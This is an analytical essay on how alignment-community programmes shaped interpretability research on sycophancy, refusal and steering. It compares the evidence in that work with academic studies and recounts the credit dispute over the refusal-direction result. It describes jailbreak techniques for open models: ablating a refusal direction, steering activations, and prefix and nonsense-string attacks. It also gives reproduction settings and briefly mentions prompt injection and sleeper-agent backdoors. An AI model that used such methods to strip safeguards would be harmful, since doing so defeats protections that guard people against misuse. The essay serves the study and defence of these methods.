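The alignment community's influence is clearest in the CAA paper. Rimsky and colleagues describe all seven of their behaviours as "alignment-relevant", and five came from a collection that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced in 2022:

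| Behaviour | Source of the questions |
|---|---|
| AI coordination | Anthropic, "Advanced AI Risk" |
| Corrigibility | Anthropic, "Advanced AI Risk" |
| Myopic reward | Anthropic, "Advanced AI Risk" |
| Survival instinct | Anthropic, "Advanced AI Risk" |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic, questions on language-processing research and politics |
| Hallucination | New questions, written with GPT-4 |
| Refusal | New questions, written with GPT-4 |

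Rimsky and colleagues used the human-written version of Perez and colleagues' "Advanced AI Risk" questions, although Perez and colleagues are best known for using language models to write test questions. Each question already had two opposing answers, which made the set very convenient for CAA.

The four behaviours from "Advanced AI Risk" are the best evidence that concern about catastrophe influenced the choice of targets. Few companies in 2023 would have worried that their chatbot might side with other AI systems against people, and language-processing researchers had not traditionally studied this. A group would be unlikely to choose that behaviour unless its members, or the people who wrote its dataset, had thought about AI systems escaping human control.

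However, this influence came from a dataset that Anthropic had released under a licence that let anyone reuse it, and did not require a programme or a philanthropic grant. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and might have recommended the questions, but Rimsky could have found them without a mentor. Tan and colleagues, mostly at University College London, later tested corrigibility and myopic reward as well. The dataset gave anyone who needed a large set of contrasting examples a reason to study the same behaviours.

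Rimsky and colleagues had to create new questions for both refusal and hallucination, so convenience does not explain why they chose these behaviours. Rimsky later mentored Arditi and Obeso in SPAR, and probably influenced how they studied refusal and perhaps their choice to study it.

### Open chat models and outside interest

The availability of models explains the timing more simply. Interpretability work on refusal requires a model that refuses requests and whose activations researchers can access. GPT-2, though popular with interpretability researchers, only continues the text it receives. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions it had trained for safety. Rimsky posted the first sycophancy results that month and moved to the chat version in August. Rimsky and colleagues say that Llama 2 Chat let them study how steering interacts with safety training.

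Nanda's open problems suggest that people wanted to do this kind of research before they had suitable models. In one, Nanda proposes studying a model trained with human feedback by CarperAI, an open-source research group, but describes the model as "forthcoming". In another, he suggests training a toy version with one or two layers and says he would be "super excited" to see the results.

Zou and colleagues found their harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B, which, like Llama 2, is an open chat model. The spread of such models explains why work on refusal and sycophancy grew quickly in the second half of 2023 better than any change in funding does. It explains the choice of behaviours less well, because chat models also differ from their predecessors in tone, answer length and many other ways that few people studied.

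Researchers outside the programmes also studied similar behaviours. Harvard's *Inference-Time Intervention*, which had government funding, steered models towards truthful answers. Rimsky and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues that reduced toxic language by steering the attention activations in every layer. In early 2024, Zheng and colleagues studied how system prompts change a model's representation of harmful requests, then optimised those prompts to make refusals more robust.

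Only the Harvard group has disclosed funding that points to an ordinary academic source, so the other two groups are weaker evidence of independent interest. Still, given all three groups and the companies' commercial motives, someone would probably have looked for directions related to truthfulness and refusal even without MATS. It is much less likely that anyone would have looked for a direction that made a model side with other AIs.

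### Why refusal?

Refusal is the hardest case for the argument, because some people in the alignment community did not think it was an alignment problem. One commenter on the April 2024 refusal post was disappointed that researchers worried about existential risk were taking companies' idea of "safety" seriously. The commenter argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, except perhaps with "corporate censorship policies". The commenter saw some value in being able to train a model to follow a company's policy against its users' wishes, but only because being unable to do even that would be worse.

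Nanda replied that the project was "interpretability work, not directly safety work". The team wanted to know whether it understood a model's internals well enough to do something useful on a real task. He thought the project had succeeded, though less than he would have liked. He did not claim that refusal was a major safety problem, and he thought it had little to do with deceptive AI, which worried him much more.

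Nanda thought refusal mattered for misuse. He thought future models might help terrorists make biological weapons and that companies would want to sell access to them, so he wanted those models to be as hard to jailbreak as possible. Another commenter thought developers should not train such models, or should destroy them once they discover what the models can do.

Other readers gave examples in which a model has to refuse in order to serve the right person. A model browsing the web might find a page telling it to ignore its instructions and send the page's author all its user's private data. The user would certainly want it to refuse. Another reader imagined someone walking up to the US president and politely asking for a nuclear strike on China. Powerful AI systems will also need to refuse people who lack the authority to give an order.

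These examples make a good case that refusal is relevant to alignment, but readers offered them after the research was done. Nanda's explanation fits the project better, though it was also disputed. One commenter did not see how the result was useful, since the team had not shown that its method improved on existing ones. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the choice of task still mattered. He argued that it is fairly easy to search a model for anything interpretable and find, for example, a feature for Arabic text. The refusal team had chosen from a small set of practically important behaviours and found something interesting, so the result was less likely to come from looking only where things are easy to find. The commenter agreed that this made the results slightly better.

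A third researcher in the discussion said this mattered so much to people in the field because interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves into thinking they have discovered something profound. One defence is to prove every step of an explanation, which is very hard, and the other is to do something new and difficult with a real system.

The alignment community therefore probably influenced the choice of refusal through its doubts about interpretability. Segerie had complained in 2023 that most mechanistic work wasn't trying to be useful, and that no technique from the field was publicly known to be in use in a leading commercial model. Nanda knew the criticism because he had commented on the draft. Visibly changing how a chatbot behaves was a good answer to it. This explains why Nanda liked the project, but not why Arditi and Obeso started it.

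The team also hoped to use the result to study deception. In the April post, they planned to check whether other behaviours learned in fine-tuning, such as those set off by backdoor triggers in Anthropic's sleeper agents, also depended on a single direction. Refusal may have appealed to them partly as an easy version of a problem they considered more important, though they do not say this.

### What scholars would have done otherwise

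MATS chose scholars for their skills and interests, so differences between them and other researchers may have existed before the programme began. The best way to measure the programme's influence would be to admit some qualified applicants at random and compare what they studied with what the rest studied.

Many newcomers already wanted to do interpretability. Segerie reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were about interpretability. Apart Research, another AI safety organisation, drew about three times as many people to its interpretability hackathons as to its other hackathons. Interpretability streams were also among the most competitive at MATS. Segerie was attracted to the field as a way to use a background in mathematics and machine learning "without asking too many questions".

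Scholars' accounts of what they would have done without MATS give some idea of its effect. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, some expected to do alignment research anyway or to work at a technology company, and 13% said they would have taken classes. One scholar expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". Another would have stayed at university and possibly worked with a PhD student on a project less relevant to alignment.

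The programme may have changed the quality or speed of the work more than its subject for people who would have done alignment research anyway. It probably also brought in people who would otherwise have gone to a technology company or taken classes. By adding researchers, a programme can increase the amount of research on refusal without persuading anyone to switch from another topic.

MATS found that 74% of the mentors who answered would have spent their mentoring time on the same projects they pursued outside the programme. One mentor said that a project on testing interpretability methods would not have happened without MATS. Another thought the main effect was letting two promising researchers try research, and said at least one of them already had an offer from a different mentor.

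These answers are limited evidence about refusal and sycophancy. MATS did not publish them by project, so readers cannot tell what Arditi or Syed expected to do. Rimsky's sycophancy work belonged to an earlier cohort. Scholars who had just received a place also had some reason to think it had made a difference.

A more informative comparison is among the 30 people who took Nanda's remote course, ten of whom he chose for the main programme. The other 20 had similar interests and the same month of training. The ten were presumably stronger researchers, which could explain any difference in how much the two groups published, but ability is less likely to determine whether someone studies refusal or grammar. If both groups went on to study much the same behaviours, the main programme probably had little influence on the choice of topic.

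## Publishing on forums first: speed, credit and disclosure

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the refusal result on a forum, as a preprint, at a workshop and at a conference. These forms differ mainly in who can block publication.

A forum post is a report that researchers put on a site such as LessWrong without anyone's approval. It can be an unfinished draft, and they can change it later. A preprint is a complete paper that researchers place in a public archive, usually arXiv, before peer review. Moderators check that it is a research paper on a suitable subject, but not whether it is correct. A workshop paper gets a fairly light review for a short meeting on a specialised topic, and researchers can often submit the same work to a conference as well. A conference paper has to satisfy several reviewers, and in machine learning it is usually the version that counts most in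 an academic career.

| Version of the refusal work | Date in 2024 | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 27 April | Nobody |
| Preprint | June | Archive moderators |
| ICML workshop paper | July | Workshop reviewers |
| NeurIPS conference paper | December | Conference reviewers |

ICML and NeurIPS are two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Arditi and colleagues presented the work at ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda helped to organise, and then published it in the main track of NeurIPS.

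The refusal post came out about seven weeks before the preprint and more than seven months before the conference. University researchers also release preprints before review, so posting on the forum made the work public only a few weeks earlier than ordinary academic practice would have. The sycophancy work took longer to become a paper. The CAA preprint came out about five months after Rimsky's first post, and the conference was about eight months after that.

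### How often scholars published

MATS surveyed people from its early cohorts and found that 68% had published some alignment research. The most common form was a LessWrong post, at 45%.

In the 2024 extension phase, around 75% of scholars released their results as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also reports 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it in one place as a share of all scholars and in another as a share of those who had released something. If the second description is right, about 43% of all scholars had a peer-reviewed paper. The surveys were small, with 16 of the 36 scholars answering the first and 18 answering the follow-up.

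MATS imposed little structure on the extension, so conference deadlines often provided some. NeurIPS submissions closed on 22 May and ICML workshop submissions on 29 May, both less than two months after the extension began. To meet the NeurIPS deadline, the refusal team must have submitted its paper within 25 days of publishing the forum post. MATS later considered setting milestones around conference deadlines and wanted to keep encouraging scholars to aim for publication. The programme therefore pushed scholars towards academic venues, even though a forum post was the easiest thing to publish.

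### What readers did with the refusal post

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* drew more than 80 comments, some resembling peer review. One reader objected that a few sample answers could not show that the altered models still worked properly, because "it is too easy to fool ourselves by not being quantitative". In a quick test then posted in the comments, an altered copy of Llama 3 8B predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original did. But the tester had compressed the original more heavily, and another reader warned that this model was especially sensitive to compression.

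A reader also pointed out that the post wrongly credited Burns and colleagues with intervening on a model's activations, and Arditi agreed to fix it. When someone else could not reproduce the result in Llama 3, Arditi supplied the exact settings: the last token at layer 12 for the 8B model, and the fifth-from-last token at layer 37 for the 70B model. He also used the comments to describe the team's analysis of nonsense-string jailbreaks before the paper was out.

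Some of the criticism was unsound. One reader complained that the supposedly harmful training prompts included advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi. Arditi replied that the reader was probably looking at a file from the same collection that the team had not used, but agreed that the collection had flaws.

Other researchers could start using the method before there was a paper to cite. On 11 May, two weeks after the original post, a LessWrong post described its use on an AI agent built on Llama 3 70B.

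Discussion under a post can also continue for years. LessWrong holds an annual review of older posts, and the refusal post became eligible at the end of 2025. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for continuous collaborative reviewing across the whole field, which they say has no standard system for auditing experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare.

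### The dispute over section 6.2

The angriest comments on the refusal post were about credit. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, posted a statement from that paper's lead author, Andy Zou. Zou said that section 6.2 of the paper, published six months earlier, "shows exactly this", and that a demonstration notebook released with the paper had already jailbroken a model by adding a "harmlessness" direction.

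In Section 6.2 of *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues begin by asking whether a model complies with a jailbreak because it makes a harmful request look safe. They recorded Vicuna 13B's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, paired the two kinds, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and found the main direction of variation in the differences. This direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy.

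Zou and colleagues then added jailbreaks to the instructions. One told the model to start its answer with "Sure, here's", which worked about half the time, and the other was a string of nonsense that nearly always worked. The direction still classified the instructions with more than 90% accuracy, so they concluded that the model still recognised the requests as harmful and complied for some other reason.

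In the second half of the section, they used the direction to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. They tried adding it to every prompt, and also tried a conditional version that strengthened or weakened the harmfulness signal according to what the model already represented. The test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| Intervention | No jailbreak: harmless followed / harmful refused | "Sure, here's" | Nonsense string |
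|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 99% | 98% / 65% | 98% / 16% |
| Direction added | 86% / 99% | 95% / 78% | 92% / 81% |
| Conditional version | 88% / 99% | 96% / 84% | 92% / 83% |

Adding the direction raised refusals of jailbroken requests from 16% to 81% in the hardest case. Without a jailbreak, it also made the model refuse harmless instructions more often. The refusal team acknowledged that this second result overlapped with its own.

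Hendrycks and Zou saw little difference between the two projects. Both had contrasted harmful with harmless instructions and used the resulting direction to change how often a model refused. They argued that adding the same direction with a negative sign was enough to stop refusals, and their notebook did this. They also regarded ablation as a special case of adding a direction, with a particular multiplier.

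Arditi agreed that making a model refuse more was not new, but defended the rest of the team's work. The direction in section 6.2 did not change when jailbreaks stopped the refusals, so it apparently represented harmfulness rather than refusal. The section covered only one model and included no attempt to stop refusals. The notebook, which the team had not known about, showed one prompt on one model. The team had tried subtracting its own direction at particular layers, but could not consistently stop refusals while keeping the answers coherent.

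Later evidence supports both sides. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which supports Arditi's first point, but in April 2024 the team had not established which of the two its own direction represented. The June paper's comparison showed that subtraction also stopped refusals, so Zou was right that reversing the sign could work. Subtraction did more damage than ablation, however, as the team's preference for ablation would suggest.

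The argument about section 6.2 also omitted a closer precedent in section 6.1, where Zou and colleagues added a direction for happiness to the 13B chat version of Llama 2. The model's compliance with 500 harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%. Arditi had written that *Representation Engineering* did not report bypassing refusal, which was true of section 6.2 but not of the whole paper. But the happiness direction was crude. In the published example, the model answers a request for help with a killing mostly in capital letters and exclamations of delight. The section reports no test of whether such answers were useful or whether the model kept its other abilities.

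Arditi apologised for leaving out a related-work section and added one on 28 April, the day after the post appeared. The team also removed the "Citing this work" section to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. Arditi said they had read section 6.2 carefully beforehand and had always planned to cite it in the paper. The team clearly knew of the earlier work, so the omission came from holding a post to a lower standard than a paper.

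Rimsky and Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, argued that the work in the post was new. Rimsky had earlier published an attempt to steer a model away from refusing, but it made the model too incoherent to be useful. Rimsky credited the team with removing refusal with little loss of other abilities, testing many models, and finding a way to edit the weights directly. Hendrycks replied that *Representation Engineering* edited weights too. Rimsky checked and found that it did so by fine-tuning, whereas the refusal team's edit required no training.

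Conmy thought that the team had handled credit badly at first but later fixed it. He rejected the suggestion of plagiarism, arguing that changing an experiment and scaling it to larger models is original work. He also objected that Hendrycks had added "This should be cited" to the first comment only after Arditi had replied. The edit made an accusation of duplicating earlier work look to later readers like a polite request for a citation, which Arditi seemed to be resisting. Unmarked edits like this make a forum a poor record of who said what and when.

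Hendrycks accepted that LessWrong was a place for rough drafts and that leaving a citation out of one was not a serious matter. But the post had a section on how to cite it, which suggested that the team expected academic credit. If researchers could claim a discovery without covering prior work, he argued, they would have a reason to post daily notes to claim it first, which would be "a race to the bottom". Rimsky answered that people should be free to share updates without a full literature review. Hendrycks agreed, as long as they did not expect others to cite them.

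The team met that condition by removing the citation section, but a dated post can still establish who was first, whether or not it asks for citations. Hendrycks's proposal would work only if other researchers also ignored such posts when deciding whom to credit.

The comment's score had quickly fallen to −18, and Hendrycks suspected that LessWrong readers resented "an outside community" imposing academic standards on them. But the dispute was not between outsiders and insiders, since the Center for AI Safety had funding from Open Philanthropy and, according to Hendrycks, the two teams had discussed *Representation Engineering* months before. Rimsky was not a neutral judge either, having mentored Arditi and Obeso in SPAR and later become an author of the refusal paper. Conmy disclosed that he knew all the post's authors. On X, Nanda agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant and promised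 to cite it, and Hendrycks said that fair coverage would settle the matter.

Most of the credit for the result has since gone to the refusal team. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, begins its account of the refusal mechanism with Arditi and colleagues but calls the general approach "linear representation engineering". Nanda later wrote that the team had "accidentally claimed some credit" for the much broader finding that models often represent concepts as directions.

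### Complaints of rediscovery

*Representation Engineering* had faced a similar complaint in 2023, six months before two of its authors made much the same one about the refusal post. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a social media post by Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel and a founder of BlackboxNLP, who welcomed the paper as important work but said that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

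Other language-processing researchers were blunter. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in another post had already been published, and that ignoring earlier work in this way was "not atypical". Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an example of credit going to the wrong paper. Nanda's guide to the field credited a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models with activation patching, the technique that Arditi and Obeso used in SPAR. Two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

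The related-work section that Arditi's team added in April 2024 credited *Representation Engineering* more fully than academic interpretability research, and it did little to answer this older complaint. Every study it cites dates from 2022 or later, and most come from the alignment community or people close to it. Language-processing researchers had already tested what information a model uses by removing it from the activations, for example in the 2021 study *Amnesic Probing*. The section does cite a 2023 method for erasing a concept at every layer, which was tested on parts of speech and gender bias.

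Publishing on forums contributed to the problem, because academics rarely saw the posts and mechanistic researchers may have taken the academics' absence as a lack of interest. But forums cannot be the whole explanation, because *Representation Engineering* was a preprint with several authors at universities and still drew Belinkov's criticism.

Formal publication did not necessarily bring the two groups together either. When mechanistic researchers began submitting to conferences, they preferred general machine-learning venues and their own workshops. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to BlackboxNLP and the main language-processing conferences, where reviewers were more likely to know the earlier work. Nanda conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023 that his community had not made this effort. The Association for Computational Linguistics had also discouraged them with preprint restrictions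 that it has since dropped. The refusal paper followed the usual pattern and went to ICML and NeurIPS, while CAA was an exception.

### Arguments against publishing interpretability

Some people in the alignment community also objected to publication on the grounds that understanding models better might help companies build more powerful ones. The argument became prominent in early 2023 after the release of H3, a language-model design that some people saw as a product of interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* recalled that worries about H3 on Twitter led to the discussion behind *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. The same commenter doubted that H3 should change anyone's mind much, saying that attempts to build extra structure into neural networks rarely succeed.

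Hobbhahn and Chan concluded in their post that there was no general answer to whether to publish, and that the decision depended mainly on how much a finding would help alignment compared with how much it would advance AI's capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe, however, cite the post as an example of people arguing against publication.

Readers disagreed about whether interpretability research could help alignment without also making AI more capable. One argued that openness would help interpretability more than capabilities research because far fewer people worked on it. Another replied that a tool good enough to make a real difference to alignment would let researchers read off how a network plays Go and rewrite the method by hand, and that this level of understanding would also help people build stronger systems. This reader thought current interpretability was safe to publish only because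 it was not yet much use for alignment. In a further comment, a reader argued that researchers who were not trying to improve training would probably not improve it by accident.

Secrecy had practical drawbacks. One commenter quoted an argument that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it. The quoted writer would accept AI advancing six months faster if everyone could then easily look inside their models. An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that students and colleagues were going to publish something anyway, and that interpretability was better than work aimed directly at making systems more capable. But recruiting academics would weaken the forums' influence over what people published.

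MATS taught scholars to consider these risks but did not tell them to keep their work secret. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* includes both balancing "risks such as capabilities advancements" and knowing how to present findings in good research judgement.

### The decision to publish the refusal method

The refusal work posed a danger because it gave anyone with a model's weights a simple way to remove its safeguards, though nobody expected it to make models more capable. The post included the formula for editing the weights and a link to a working notebook.

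Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing the result created no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples could cheaply undo safety training, and all the models in the study had public base versions without any safety training. They thought the result was worth sharing as further evidence that safety training was fragile. They hoped it would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and encourage people to develop stronger safeguards.

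The researchers acknowledged that their method was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning but gave this little weight. In the comments, though, Nanda presented its low cost as one of its main attractions, since it could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes. If ease mattered that much to researchers, it would probably matter to other users too.

Nanda had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without safeguards would fine-tune one, and that one person could share the result with everyone else. "I was wrong on that one", he later wrote, "there was real demand!" He thinks the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. This mattered most to hobbyists with little computing power.

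He still thinks publishing did little harm, because people would have had jailbroken open models anyway. But he is judging his own decision, and the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face aren't enough to establish whether he is right. They show that people wanted such models, but not what people did with them or how many would have made the effort to fine-tune models instead.

The benefits the team hoped for are also hard to measure. Nanda believes the work probably made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, but he does not know whether anyone acted differently as a result. The work did prompt some research on defences, including a Meta paper on protecting models against the technique, which he calls one of his favourite follow-ups.

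The team published the method in a forum post first and decided on its own whether it was safe to release. Peer review could not have changed that decision, because the method had been public for weeks by the time the NeurIPS reviewers received the paper. Any paper that first appears as a preprint is also public before review, but waiting for the preprint would have given the team until June to reconsider.

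## Standards of evidence compared with academic interpretability

Referees could not stop the release of the refusal method, but they and other readers could still judge the evidence for it. A study of a model's internals can meet or miss six separate standards:

- Causal intervention: the researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.
- Control condition: they repeat the experiment with something that should not work, such as a random direction.
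- Strong baseline: they compare their method with the best existing way of doing the same job, and tune both with equal care.
- Generalisation: they test the result on examples of a different kind from those they used to find it.
- Validity: they check that their score measures the behaviour they say it measures.
- Replication: they repeat the experiment on models of different sizes from different developers.

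A steering vector might change the behaviour of ten different models, but by less than adding one sentence to the prompt would. The evidence for it would then be strong on intervention and replication but weak on comparison with a prompting baseline.

### Where probing research learned to use controls

In the late 2010s, many language-processing researchers who probed models for grammar took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned grammar. But a probe is a trained classifier, and a powerful one might learn the task on its own.

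In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to test whether a probe has memorised its task instead of reading information from the model. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. No model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one "selectivity". In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so it would be better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy.

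Controls do not show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, a problem Yonatan Belinkov covered in a 2022 review. Some academics had already begun to test this with interventions. So before the MATS work on sycophancy and refusal began, university researchers had worked out that they needed both controls and interventions.

### Two steering papers

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) has a close academic counterpart in *Inference-Time Intervention*, which appeared six months earlier. Both steer Llama models with a difference of means.

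The Harvard team wanted LLaMA 7B to answer TruthfulQA's 817 questions more truthfully. They paired the questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 question-answer pairs, and trained a linear probe on each attention head's activations at the end of each pair. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was 83.3% accurate. Probe accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, so the team suspected that the activations contained information that was not being used in the answers.

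They then altered the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate, at every token the model wrote:

head output → head output + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α, usually 15 or 20, sets the strength.

Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the two rates, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get no credit for its perfect honesty. The table compares methods that each used 5% of the questions as training data or examples, with scores in per cent:

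| Method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, unaltered | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Sample answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Sample answers and steering | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Steering beat fine-tuning but did worse than putting sample answers in the prompt, and combining steering with sample answers scored only 2 points higher than sample answers alone. The result is credible partly because the team compared steering with strong alternatives. Fine-tuning on the questions alone damaged the model's general ability to predict text, so they alternated it with training on ordinary web pages. They included sample answers because earlier research had found them hard to beat on this test.

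They also tried steering with random directions, choosing the best strength separately for each kind of direction. Random directions scored 31.2%, barely above the unaltered model's 30.5%. A direction from Contrast-Consistent Search scored 33.4%, the probes' directions 34.8%, and the difference of means 42.3%. The improvement therefore depended on the direction, not just on disturbing the model.

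The team tested whether the effect extended beyond TruthfulQA by applying the same directions and settings to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In all three tests the model chose between given answers, which is easier than writing a truthful one.

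Steering had larger effects on Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions. It raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. Vicuna's score for truthfulness alone rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. This implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the gain in truthfulness evidently came from giving fewer informative answers.

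| Standard | CAA | *Inference-Time Intervention* |
|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Adds and subtracts a vector at one layer | Adds directions in 48 attention heads |
| Control condition | Unsteered model, opposite sign | Unsteered model, random directions |
| Strong baseline | Simple instructions, untuned fine-tuning | Adjusted fine-tuning, sample answers |
| Generalisation | From answer letters to open-ended answers | To three other sets of questions |
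| Validity | Seven behaviours, some with misleading scores | One kind of truthfulness, with a human check |
| Replication | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | LLaMA 7B and two models made from it |

The Harvard work has better controls and baselines. Rimsky and colleagues compared a vector with its opposite, which shows that the sign matters but not how much effect an arbitrary vector of the same length would have. Kelkar and colleagues later found that random vectors produced more than half of CAA's shift in preference in one model.

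The academic work is also more careful about validity. The Harvard team state that TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, which is only one aspect of truth. They also rated answers themselves, without knowing which came from the steered model, and found that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

CAA was a harder test of generalisation, because its vectors came from single answer letters and had to change whole conversations. It also covered many more behaviours. Both papers were weak on replication, since each used models from a single family.

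### Two studies of refusal

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful content. Such a prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make it more likely to refuse.

The researchers, at Tsinghua University, UCLA and Tencent, had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless requests that began with the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They removed pairs whose harmless request GPT-3.5 itself refused, checked the rest by hand, and matched their lengths. This left 100 harmful requests averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. Eight chat models then answered each request 20 times with no safety prompt and 20 times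 with each of three safety prompts.

Safety prompts worked unevenly. OpenChat 3.5 answered 67% of harmful requests without a safety prompt and 12% with Llama 2's official one. A shortened version reduced the share only from 65% to 55% in the first version of Mistral's chat model. The official prompt also increased the share of harmless requests that Llama 2 refused, from 4% to 21%.

The models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not separate them noticeably further. All three prompts moved both kinds of request in similar directions, towards a region where refusals were more common. This supports the explanation that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse.

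Zheng and colleagues used this finding to train better prompts. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with adjustable lists of numbers, left the model itself unchanged, and estimated a refusal direction from how often the model refused each request. For each request, they measured how far the trained prompt had moved the activation along that direction:

Δ = f(x_new) − f(x_old)

Here x_new and x_old are the activations with the trained and original prompts, and f converts an activation into the estimated log-odds of a refusal. The training loss is −log s(Δ) for harmful requests and −log(1 − s(Δ)) for harmless ones, where s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no movement (Δ = 0), the loss is 0.69 for both kinds of request. A movement of 2 towards refusal lowers the loss to 0.13 for a harmful request but raises it to 2.13 for a harmless one. A separate penalty discourages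 changes in other parts of the activation.

The main baseline was ordinary prompt tuning, which used the same 200 requests but trained the prompt to reproduce example responses. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the eight models answered:

| Test | No safety prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Ordinary prompt tuning | Training along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
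| MaliciousInstruct, questions | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvBench, commands | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| AdvBench with nonsense strings | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Refusals of new harmless requests also fell, from 7.1% with Llama 2's prompt to 2.0% with the trained one. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 62.5% to 63.5%, while the baseline, ordinary prompt tuning, lowered it to 56.3%. Some of the baseline's failures don't show in the averages. When the requests included nonsense strings, it raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 27%.

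The researchers then left out parts of the training objective. Without the refusal term, the models answered 7.8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and 10.0% of the AdvBench ones, nearly as many as with the original prompt. Without the penalty for other changes, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 52.6%.

| Standard | Arditi and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Adds and removes the direction itself | Trains a prompt that moves activations along it |
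| Control condition | Unaltered models, random text in the jailbreak study | Matched requests, training with parts left out |
| Strong baseline | Six other jailbreaks | Hand-written prompts, ordinary prompt tuning |
| Generalisation | New collections of harmful requests | New kinds of wording, nonsense strings |
| Validity | Stock phrases and a safety classifier, reported separately | Stock phrases for harmless requests, a classifier for harmful ones |
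| Replication | 13 models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Eight models, all around 7 billion |

Arditi and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence because refusals stopped when they removed the direction itself. Zheng and colleagues trained a prompt, which can affect a model in many ways, so they show only that the direction is a useful target for training. The refusal paper also replicates its result across a much wider range of models, while all eight models in Zheng and colleagues' academic study descend from either Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

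The academic study by Zheng and colleagues has much cleaner data than the refusal paper, whose harmful and harmless instructions differed in style as well as harmfulness. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch by replacing their matched harmful questions with AdvBench commands. Prompts trained on the new data prevented harmful answers just as well, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%, probably because the training had picked up the difference in format. A similar mismatch might explain part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores when the MATS team removed their refusal direction, though nobody has tested this.

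The refusal paper and the paper by Zheng and colleagues use measures of similar validity. Both use a Meta classifier to judge answers to harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues count any safe answer as a refusal, which would include gibberish. The refusal paper uses two separate scores, which make such cases easier to spot.

In both pairs of papers, which were matched by subject, the academics put more work into isolating the cause of an effect. The MATS researchers tested more behaviours in one pair and more models in the other. Two pairs are too few to establish how the two communities differ in general.

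### The argument over baselines

A critic commenting on the April 2024 refusal post could not see how the result was useful. The critic argued that working on a practical problem helps mainly because such problems come with well-tuned baselines, and that the post had no results readers could compare with them. The post therefore did not reduce the critic's "probability that your techniques are fake".

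Rohin Shah, who had defended the choice of task, accepted that the method had not yet beaten well-tuned alternatives. Lawrence Chan, who had warned how easily interpretability researchers fool themselves, was defending the study of harmful requests in general, which was a narrower claim than the critic supposed. He did not think these results were better grounded than other work on steering and probes.

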